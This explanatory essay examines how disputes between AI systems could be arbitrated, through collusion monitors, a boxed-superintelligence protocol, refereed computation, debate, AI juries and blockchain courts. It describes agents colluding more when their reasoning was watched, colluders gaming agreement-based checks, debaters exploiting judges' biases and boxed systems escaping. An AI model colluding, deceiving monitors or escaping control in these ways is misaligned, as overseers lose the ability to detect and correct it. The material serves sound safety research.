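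The disagreement is mostly about how well AI systems could predict and trust one another. Drexler's case is stronger for limited systems that answer separate questions and can't see what the others do, while Yudkowsky and Soares's is stronger for general systems that understand their situation and could seize the power that keeps them in check. A particular group of mandated systems would be much harder to place between these two cases, and its place could change as developers replaced the systems with more capable ones.

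### Experiments on collusion

Researchers have begun to study collusion among language-model agents directly. The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told some agents that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored. This generally reduced collusion, but only slightly.

In one case, an agent whose prompt implicitly encouraged collusion colluded significantly more when it learned that its thoughts would be monitored. The language models that assessed its written reasoning didn't rate it as noticeably more suspicious. These models were small, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so a better monitor might have detected a change. The result still counts against relying on a warning alone, or on a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning.

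*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes a way to test monitors of this kind. A group of language-model agents must make a joint decision, and a hidden subset tries to steer the group towards a particular outcome. If there are two or more colluders, they share a private channel. The monitor has no access to that channel or to the agents' instructions, and it isn't told how many agents are colluding. It must decide whether to raise an alarm and which agents to name.

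The comparison groups include honest agents that coordinate in private, agents that are told to collude but refuse, and groups that openly favor the same outcome because of its cost. A monitor that reacts only to private messages or to agreement would wrongly flag some of these groups. In the power-line case, the two systems might agree to cut the power because they had made a deal or because the evidence was overwhelming.

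False alarms matter even more if collusion is rare. Suppose 10 groups in 1,000 collude, and a monitor flags 90% of them but also 5% of the honest groups. It will raise about 59 alarms, of which only nine will be correct. Somebody has to investigate all 59, and the colluding systems can point to the 50 false alarms in their defence.

The test also depends on what counts as collusion. Researchers can count every attempt or only those in which all the colluders vote for the target. A monitor that recognises only successful plots may miss one that failed by chance and could succeed next time. In the main experiments, the researchers instruct some AI systems to collude but don't change the underlying models, so the test measures how well a monitor detects collusion, not how often AI systems would collude without being told to.

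### The Multi-Box Protocol

The computer scientist Avraham Yair Negozio, in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), proposes a circle of superintelligent systems that check one another without human judges. Each system is isolated in a "box" and can't talk to people, or to the other systems directly. It can only use a shared interface to submit proofs that it is aligned, request changes to itself, report hidden messages, and evaluate what the others submit. It can read the other systems' submissions but not their evaluations.

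Systems gain reputation for correct evaluations and lose it for incorrect ones. A system leaves its box if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof of alignment. Any system caught hiding messages in its submissions is terminated immediately, and the system that reported it gains a lot of reputation.

No human checks the answers, so Negozio treats the majority vote of the "consistent group" as the truth. This is the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another. He compares the method to a professor questioning students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students will give the same answer, but liars who haven't agreed on one beforehand probably won't.

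Negozio's mathematics works under his assumptions. If two honest systems each make independent mistakes on 10% of questions, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). He assumes that any pair with at least one dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With ten systems, 200 shared questions and a threshold of 66% agreement, his formula gives at least a 98.9% chance that the consistent group contains all the honest systems and no others.

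The protocol depends mostly on its assumption about dishonest pairs, which rules out successful collusion from the start. Negozio justifies the assumption by saying that the systems are very different and can't communicate. But two systems that accept every proof will always agree without communicating, and they have a reason to accept every proof, since he assumes that all the systems want to leave their boxes. If six of the ten followed this policy, they would be the largest consistent group, and the protocol would treat their answers as the truth.

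Strulovici makes a similar point about investigators who report at the same time. Even if there is an equilibrium in which they tell the truth, there are always others in which they all give a prearranged answer. In Negozio's example, the students might all say "front left" because it is the obvious choice.

A dishonest system could also pass by being honest nearly all the time. Suppose it evaluates 199 of the 200 questions exactly as an honest system would, and lies about one proof to get an ally released. Its agreement with any honest system would fall by at most half a percentage point, so it would stay in the consistent group. The protocol measures overall agreement, but a single wrongful release could be a disaster.

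Negozio suggests running several separate groups and releasing their candidates only after each has checked the others' records. One aligned candidate could then block the release of a misaligned one, much like Hurwicz's intervenor. This helps if at least one candidate is aligned, but a misaligned candidate could also use its veto to block the release of aligned ones.

Negozio leaves open how to build superintelligent systems that are different enough, and how to contain them. He also concedes that more boxes mean a greater risk of escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape would be nearly 10%. He keeps people out of the process because they are slow and a superintelligence might deceive them. But if the consistent group were wrong, no outsider could overrule it before the protocol released a system.

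## A weak judge who checks one decisive step

Negozio's protocol doesn't use human judges. But a slow judge can still settle a dispute between much stronger parties if they have to narrow it down to one step that the judge can check. Such a judge, called a referee, doesn't need to understand the whole case, contrary to the assumption behind the regress argument.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can check that both players follow the rules and count the score at the end to see who won.

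### Halving a disputed computation

The method is simplest for computer programs. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a customer who rents computing power from several servers and trusts none of them. The customer gives every server the same job. If the results differ, the customer's own weak computer acts as referee and finds the correct result, as long as at least one server is honest. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation.

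Suppose the two systems in the power-line case agree to run the same epidemic program on the same data, but the disease-control system reports 20% and the grid system reports 2%. Each step of the program changes the computer's state (everything in its memory and processor) in a fixed way, so at least one system must have gone wrong at some step. The states are too large to send to the referee, so the systems send cryptographic fingerprints of them, like those AgentCity uses for its logs. In practice, two different states never have the same fingerprint.

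Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Each system commits to a final result by sending the referee a fingerprint of its final state.
2. If the fingerprints differ, the referee asks both systems for the fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. If those match, the disagreement began later, so the referee keeps the second half. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
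4. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step is left. The systems agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it.
5. One system supplies the few memory entries that the step uses, and the referee carries out the step itself.

A program with eight steps might go like this:

| Round | State compared | Do the fingerprints match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
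| 1 | After step 4 | Yes | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | After step 6 | No | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | After step 5 | Yes | 6 |

The referee then carries out step 6 and sees which system got it right. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a dispute over a program with 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 rounds, and the referee still runs only one step. Running the whole program at a million steps a second would take nearly 13 days.

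The referee also has to know that the memory entries it receives are genuine. Each system builds its fingerprint as a tree, combining the fingerprints of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains at the top. For a memory of about a billion entries (2³⁰), a system can prove that an entry belongs to the agreed state by sending just 30 other fingerprints from the tree.

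A dishonest system can lie about the halfway states too, but this won't help it. The honest system always reports the true state, so any state they agree on is true. So the search ends at a step where both systems start from the same true state and only the honest one gets the next state right.

The guarantee disappears if neither system is honest. The referee may catch one lie and accept another, and if both systems report the same false result, it has no dispute to examine. (*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes a large reward for a party that betrays such a deal.)

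This largely stops the error regress for this kind of question. The referee could still make a mistake, but anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat its one check. Its ruling can therefore be final without review by a more capable body.

### Three hundred dishonest parties

With more than two parties, a group of liars can try to exhaust the honest party. In Canetti and colleagues' version, the referee may eliminate only one liar at a time, so the honest party's work grows in proportion to the number of liars. A knockout tournament would be much faster, but a liar could claim the correct final result, represent the honest party in a match and lose on purpose.

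Nehab and Teixeira fix this by making each party commit at the start to a fingerprint that covers the intermediate states as well as the final one. Parties with the same commitment form a team, and no member can change the committed states during the dispute. Very long programs need several rounds of commitments, each covering a shorter stretch of the computation in more detail than the last.

Nehab and Teixeira tested this on a fictional electricity market. The program checked the signatures on the smart-meter records of 100 households and calculated what each owed, which took about 10.2 billion steps. One honest party beat 300 dishonest ones, some of which changed a household's data just after the signature check. The tournament took 128 minutes on a single shared machine, and they estimate it would take 36 minutes if each party had eight processor cores of its own. A single match took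 about four minutes with eight cores, so a dispute of this size between two systems might just fit into the power-line case's ten minutes.

### Dispute games on blockchains

Refereed delegation already protects money on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that all repeat the same calculations, which makes it hard to falsify but slow. A rollup does the calculations elsewhere and posts the results to the blockchain. An "optimistic" rollup treats each result as correct unless somebody challenges it within a set time, called the challenge period. A challenge starts a dispute game much like the search above, with a program on the blockchain as the referee.

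If the challenge succeeds, the blockchain reverses the false result and usually takes the deposit of whoever posted that result, according to *Unaligned Incentives* (2025). Nobody else has to enforce the ruling, because the referee's own records determine who owns the money. A referee in the power-line case could not enforce its own ruling unless somebody connected it to the breaker.

The main drawback is delay. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the major optimistic rollups set challenge periods of roughly seven days. This is longer than the calculations need, to protect an honest challenger against an attacker who gains enough influence over the blockchain to keep the challenger's moves off it for a while. Each player also has a clock, as in chess. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)*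 (2025) gives the usual limit as one week per player, so a game can last two weeks.

Seven days is about 1,000 times as long as the disease-control system can wait. Rollup users can often avoid the delay because somebody with spare cash can pay them immediately and wait for the result, but nobody can do the same with a blackout. Direct, protected connections between the two systems and the referee would remove much of the reason for a long wait, but whoever controlled those connections could block a challenge.

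*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the arrangement also depends on at least one honest checker watching for false results. It proposes random attention tests, which resemble Rahman's planted violations. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) finds that current rewards may be too small to make checkers challenge a false claim. This should be less of a problem in the power-line case, where each system has its own reason to examine the other's claim.

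Some rollups avoid disputes by attaching a short cryptographic proof to every batch of results. The blockchain checks the proof before accepting the batch. Nobody has to wait for a challenger, and the method works even if no party is honest. But Nehab and Teixeira wrote in 2022 that producing such a proof took several orders of magnitude more computing than the original calculation, which would be a serious obstacle with ten minutes left.

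### Debates in ordinary language

Most disputes don't involve a program that both sides have agreed to run. Irving and colleagues propose a similar method for arguments in words. Two AI systems of about equal strength each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

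In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the one line of argument that each side thinks matters most. This works only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that experiments will have to show when that is true.

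They support the idea with a theorem that replaces the human judge with a computer program, *H*. The program must be quick, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. If each debater makes one statement, the first debater can win whenever

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is some statement *x* for which no reply *y* from the second debater changes the verdict. Every further statement adds another layer. With enough layers, *H* can judge any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, *H* could judge only problems whose answers come with a short proof. These problems form the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

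The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues add that debate can't work if a debater can fake the evidence it reveals.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them honestly. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they couldn't falsify, to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, but the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%. Committing to a claim early made lying harder, much as it does in Nehab and Teixeira's tournament.

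Disputes like the one over the epidemic are especially hard to judge this way because models of an outbreak usually include random events, such as whether one passenger infects another. A dishonest debater could choose the results of these events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely. A judge who checked one step would find nothing wrong.

### When nobody can find the false step

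The honest party must also be able to find the false step. It always can in refereed delegation, because it ran the program itself and can compare every state. It may not be able to when the argument is in words. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the "obfuscated argument" problem, in which a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument that would take an honest debater impossibly long to refute.

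Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater may know that at least one of the million claims is false but have no practical way to tell which. If it challenges one at random, it will probably choose a true claim and lose. In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but an argument about an epidemic may have no such test.

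*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by restricting the arguments. A debater has to write out its reasoning in full, and a patient human must in principle be able to check all of it. The reasoning can include questions that need human judgement, such as whether a medical study has serious flaws. The other debater points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Under these conditions, the honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than the reasoning itself takes (proportional to *T* log *T* for *T* steps), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

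The debate can also include random events. One debater states the probability of each event, and both contribute to a random number that decides whether it happens. Suppose the stated probability that a passenger becomes infected is 30%, and the debaters supply 0.6 and 0.9. The sum is 1.5, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the passenger stays healthy. Neither debater can steer the outcome alone, and the one who didn't state the probability can ask the judge to check whether 30% was reasonable.

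This version requires that small changes in human judgement have little effect on the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" from human judges changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final conclusion must change by less than *K* percentage points. The number of human judgements needed then depends on *K*² but not on the length of the argument.

That number can still be very large. If *K* is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human judgements of the one disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100), because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability. Nobody could collect that many in ten minutes. Better constants might reduce the number of judgements, since the theorem only describes how it grows.

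The judge has to read much less if the dispute involves no human judgement or chance. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge needs at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits if the computation consists of logic gates that each turn two bits into one. With 2⁴⁰ gates, that is 43 bits: 40 to identify the disputed gate, two for its inputs and one for its claimed output. One debater has to write out about a trillion values, and the other has to find the mistake.

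In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate for cases where the honest side can't find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and argue about it. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't exploit it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as a set of conditions under which this step-by-step debate remains reliable. The main condition is stability, meaning small errors in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. An argument that depends entirely on a long chain of nearly certain steps might not meet this condition.

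### Experiments with weak judges

The theorems assume that a judge who reaches the decisive step will evaluate it correctly, or at least predictably. Only experiments can show how often real judges meet this assumption.

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges gave the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on tasks where the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

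*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recorded what people believed beforehand and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

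Among people who judged a debate alone, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate did correct false beliefs. But an arbiter who is right 57.6% of the time is only slightly more useful than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. In the opening example, where two systems are each wrong in 10 cases out of 100, this arbiter would reduce wrongful approvals from 10 to about 8.6 in 100.

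A referee could decline to rule unless it is confident. In Carro and colleagues' data, judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But only 27.6% of judgements reached that level, so another body would have to decide the rest.

The results for model judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models started with far more correct answers than the people did, so their accuracy had less room to rise and further to fall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for subjects with verifiable answers, which suit a referee best.

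Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Neither side could invent evidence. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

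The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would favour the tricks that work best. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong side would cancel the whole advantage over a coin toss that Carro and colleagues found.

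### What a referee could settle about the power line

Refereed delegation best suits the alleged breach, in which the grid system accuses the disease-control system of reporting a false estimate. If the two sides rerun a saved copy of the disease-control system and get different results, the referee can check the first step on which they differ. But the copy must run exactly the same way every time. Nehab and Teixeira used an emulator designed for this, whereas large AI models can give slightly different results on different hardware. Their emulator also took 109 seconds to run about ten billion steps, so a program with 2⁴⁰ steps would take it more than three hours.

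A referee could also check whether a sensor reading in the log carries the laboratory's signature. The signature would show that nobody had changed the reading since the sensor signed it, but not that the sensor was working.

The original dispute over the facts is harder. The two systems probably use different models, and each may have run its own correctly, in which case there is no wrong step to find. They could debate the models' assumptions instead, but the gap between 20% and 2% may not come from one decisive assumption. The odds differ by a factor of about 12, which ten separate disagreements could produce if each changed the odds by a factor of 1.29. If the referee corrected the disease-control system on one of them, its estimate would fall from 20% to about 16%, still far above the 3% threshold. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so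 that an opponent can attack a point only for overconfidence. A weak judge would then have to decide whether a factor of 1.29 was overconfident, which is much harder than checking a calculation.

A conflict between mandates has no hidden error to find. A debate might narrow the dispute to whether "any measure necessary" includes cutting off a hospital, or whether a death the grid system causes should count twice. The judge would then have much less to read, but nobody could confirm the judge's answer by repeating the check.

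Even on checkable questions, somebody has to write the referee's rules, which determine which program both systems must run, which data count and how long each side has to reply. In Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, a team that misses a deadline loses even if it is right, so a short deadline favours the faster system. And if the grid system objects that the epidemic program was the wrong one, the referee can't settle that objection by running another step of the program.

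## Larger juries, repeated appeals and the right to leave

When a dispute has no single step that a referee can check, someone has to judge the whole dispute. Designers could assign several judges from a large pool and let the loser appeal to a larger jury. Each judge would still make mistakes, but wrong final rulings might become rare enough to tolerate. Parties who distrust even the largest jury could have the right to leave rather than be bound by its ruling.

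### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for larger juries in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each judge independently has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%.

For example, if five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in about 84% of cases. This is the sum of the cases where exactly three are right (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%), exactly four are right (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36%) and all five are right (0.7⁵, or 17%). The majority is right in 92% of cases with 11 judges and 98% with 23.

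The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that crowds are wise only in suitable circumstances. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a faulty sensor misleads most of them, adding judges makes the ruling worse. A jury of five is right in 32% of cases, and a jury of eleven in 25%. The theorem doesn't apply at all if nobody can say what the correct answer would be, as with whether a death that the grid system causes should count double.

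The jurors also need the right question. In the power-line case, suppose they all believe the probability of a release is 20%. If someone asks them whether the pathogen has escaped, they will sensibly vote no, and the power will stay on. They should vote on whether the probability is above 3%.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

Now suppose that in 10% of cases something misleads every judge in the pool, such as a false claim about the pathogen they all learned in training. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, so each must be right in about 78% of the remaining cases (0.7 ÷ 0.9). If their mistakes in those cases are independent, the majority performs as follows:

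| Judges | Accuracy if all mistakes are independent | Accuracy if all share a mistake in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| 23 | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 90% |

A million judges would still get the misleading 10% wrong. The two columns are almost the same for a jury of five, so a designer who tested only small juries could easily miss the problem.

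Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the limit generally. If all the models are wrong together in a share *β* of cases, no method that chooses one of their answers can be right in more than 1 − *β* of cases. The limit also applies to votes that give better judges more weight and to systems that pick a different judge for each case.

Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine *β*. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in one case out of eight. But suppose the number of wrong judges is always one or three, with each of the four possible patterns equally likely. Any two judges' mistakes are still independent, yet all three judges are wrong in one case out of four. If the number is always zero or two, they are never all wrong. Designers therefore have to test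 the whole pool together, on cases with known answers.

### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them, so a jury of the best models available would tend to share more mistakes.

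*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a jury of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Independent judges with the same individual error rates, deciding by majority vote, would have matched the human majority about 94% of the time. The actual jury matched it 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best single member at 71.8%. On two related tests, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

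Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation *φ*, the number is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The measured correlation, *φ*, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury and independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right in only 90.9% of cases.

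People disagreed strongly on a third of Kohli's sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That makes the test results harder to interpret, but a disputed mandate would probably also allow more than one reasonable reading.

Chen measured the ceiling on 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice answers, all the models in a pool failed the same 12.7%, which is worse than the 10% in the example above. That figure depends partly on the panel of AI judges that graded the answers, which may share mistakes too.

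A majority vote can fall well below the ceiling, which is the accuracy that a perfect way of choosing among the answers could achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Several of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not been given, so an incomplete case file can also make a whole jury err together.

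Juries sometimes help a little. In the medical tests of *From Small to Large* (2026), the best possible committee of four models reached 89.4% and the best single model reached 88.3%, but the committee cost 3.1 times as much. A vote among all twelve models reached 88.0% at 10.2 times the cost. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury beat the best judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to juries, because designers may not know which judge is best. A jury protects them from choosing a bad one. Juries are also harder to bribe, especially if nobody knows who will serve until the case begins.

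### The Internet Court

On 10 July 2026, 27 companies launched the Internet Court, a standard for settling disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people and businesses. The GenLayer Foundation leads the project. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), two agents can make a deal in plain language, put the money in escrow (where neither can spend it until the deal is complete) and settle any disagreement without a person. By contrast, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator leaves the award to a human.

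An early version, which Heurist (2026) listed in March, ran on a test network. The agents' agreement contained a statement to judge, guidelines for judging it and a definition of acceptable evidence. If both agents reported the same outcome, the case ended at once. If they disagreed, an AI jury could rule for either party or declare the outcome undetermined.

The jurors are "validators", computers whose operators deposit GenLayer's GEN tokens and connect to language models. GenLayer describes the procedure as follows:

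1. Software picks a small group of validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader proposes a ruling, and the others check it and vote.
3. If a majority accepts the ruling, it holds provisionally for a period called the finality window.
4. During that window, anyone can post a bond and appeal.

According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen an appealed case. If they do, a new leader proposes a fresh ruling, and the old and new validators vote on it together. The jury doubles with each further appeal, and GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* specifies that its size stays odd, so a jury that starts with five validators would grow to 11, then 23, then 47. Appellants receive a reward if they turn out to be right and may lose their bond if they don't.

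Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* reports that the jury rules within minutes. Albert Castellana, whose company built the system, told the magazine that it could settle a $10,000 dispute for a few cents and is not meant to compete with the courts. GenLayer says that it is not a court and that its rulings are not automatically legally binding.

The figures for speed and cost come from the service's sellers and cover only a first ruling, not the appeals that may follow. Forbes Hrvatska reported that use of the system was still limited at launch. One user was Collective Memory, a social platform that pays people for photographs and videos and sometimes needs a ruling on a disputed image. The Sociable discloses a commercial link to a company in its article, so its coverage isn't fully independent.

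A large caseload would show that agents use the court, but not that it rules correctly. To measure its accuracy, someone would have to submit disputes with known answers. GenLayer argues from Condorcet's theorem that a group of "independent reasoners" is more likely to be right than any individual. Kohli's and Chen's results make that independence doubtful for language models in general, although neither tested GenLayer's juries.

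### Mistakes that survive an appeal

An appeal to a larger jury mostly corrects mistakes that the jurors made independently. In the table above, a jury of five with shared mistakes is wrong in 16.9% of cases. The whole pool is wrong in 10% of cases, which account for 59% of the jury's wrong rulings, and no appeal to the same pool will correct them. A jury of eleven is wrong in 11.8% of cases, and 85% of those are shared mistakes, so as appeals continue, further appeals can correct a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

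GenLayer's practice of letting the earlier jurors vote again could make appeals weaker still. If all five of the first jurors were wrong and none of them changes their vote, all six new jurors have to be right to outvote them. That happens only 12% of the time (0.7⁶), even if the jurors' mistakes are independent. A fresh jury of eleven would be right 92% of the time. The earlier jurors may change their votes when they see the new leader's proposal, but if they run the same models on the same evidence, they may well not.

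### Where the appeals stop

GenLayer's appeals have to end because it allows at most 1,000 active validators. A jury that starts with five reaches 767 after seven appeals and can't double again. The final round is binding. A thousand validators are harder to corrupt than one, but no other body in the system can overturn their ruling, so the pool as a whole breaches the premise that no arbiter may be both final and unchecked.

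Most disputes would end much earlier because of the cost. If each validator charged one cent, a jury of five would cost 5 cents and a jury of 767 would cost $7.67, which is trivial in a dispute over $10,000 but more than the whole price of a $5 purchase. The appellant also risks losing the bond. A party stops appealing when another appeal costs more than it expects to gain. A party with more money can afford to take more risks, so the last ruling may stand only because the loser ran out of money.

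A jury can also fail to reach a majority, in which case GenLayer may mark the result as undetermined. A contract could then return or divide the escrowed money. In the power-line case, an undetermined result would favour the grid system.

Appeals would come too late in that case anyway, so it would be better to start with the largest jury available. GenLayer lets someone pay for every validator to judge a case at once. This saves time but doesn't raise the limit that shared mistakes place on the jury's accuracy.

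### Paying jurors to agree

The Internet Court uses GenLayer alongside two older systems, Kleros and UMA. Kleros is an arbitration system on the Ethereum blockchain that relies on economic incentives instead of the honesty of a few individuals. Its jurors, who are mostly people, deposit tokens, and those who deposit more are more likely to be selected. A loser who pays the fees can appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of three grows to seven on the first appeal and 15 on the second.

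Kleros takes tokens from jurors whose votes differ from the final ruling and gives them to jurors whose votes match it. After an appeal, the last jury's ruling determines which earlier jurors gain or lose tokens. This gives careless or corrupt jurors a reason to vote honestly if they expect later juries to find the truth.

But it also rewards a juror for predicting a mistake. Suppose a juror gains one token for matching the final ruling and loses one for differing from it. The juror is sure that the grid system is right but expects an 80% chance that the final jury will rule for the disease-control system. On average, the juror would lose 0.6 tokens by voting honestly and gain 0.6 by voting dishonestly. AI jurors that know which models the others run might make such predictions easily, and then a shared mistake could survive even if some of them had noticed it.

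### Disputed votes on Polymarket

UMA shows what can happen when a few people hold many of the votes. It settles disputed outcomes for Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. If someone challenges a proposed outcome, UMA token holders vote on it, and those who have staked more tokens get more votes.

In March 2025, token holders voted on how to settle a Polymarket market about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. People had bet about $7 million on it. The result was "yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. According to press reports, one holder with three accounts cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

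A quarter of the votes doesn't prove that the holder decided the outcome, but a holder with 25% needs only a little over a third of the remaining votes to win. UMA also penalises votes against the majority, which gave the other voters a financial reason to join the side they expected to win. A large holder who is known to favour one side can therefore attract votes without persuading anyone that the side is right.

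A bigger dispute followed in the summer of 2025, over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit. More than $200 million had changed hands in that market. UMA's voters decided "no", although several news organisations had described his outfit as a suit. More evidence could hardly have settled it, because the photographs were already public. The voters had to interpret the word "suit", as an arbiter would have to interpret "necessary" in the disease-control system's mandate.

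These are two of the most notorious cases among many markets, most of which nobody disputes, so they are poor evidence of how often UMA gets things wrong. But they show that there can be far fewer independent judges than accounts.

### Augur's fork

Augur, an earlier prediction market, lets users escape a majority they don't trust. Holders of its REP tokens back an outcome with a deposit, and anyone who disagrees can back a different outcome with a larger one. If a single challenge reaches 2.5% of all the tokens, Augur forks into separate versions, one for each possible outcome. Holders then have up to 60 days to move their tokens permanently into the version they prefer.

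Traders can then choose which version to use. If one version records an outcome everybody knows is false, few people will want to bet there, and its tokens should lose most of their value. Nobody has to force the two sides to agree, because each can continue with its own record.

Even after a fork, the version that attracts the most tokens determines the payout in the disputed market, and unfinished markets can move only to that version. A trader who thinks the majority lied can avoid that version in future but can't recover a lost bet by leaving.

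The threat that honest users will leave is supposed to prevent the lie. Suppose all the tokens are worth $100 million. An attacker who wants a majority has to hold more than $50 million worth, and most of that value could disappear when honest users leave. Stealing a $20 million payout would not be worth it, but stealing $80 million might be. So the deterrent works only while the tokens are worth enough compared with the bets they protect.

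### Leaving a mandated system

The right to leave can replace a final ruling if the parties can divide what they are disputing and neither side's choice then harms the other. Escrowed money meets both conditions, and next year's vaccine stocks might too. If the disease-control system and a rival system recommend different plans, two regions could divide the doses and each follow the plan it prefers. They would still need a rule for dividing the doses, such as by population, and they could disagree about that rule.

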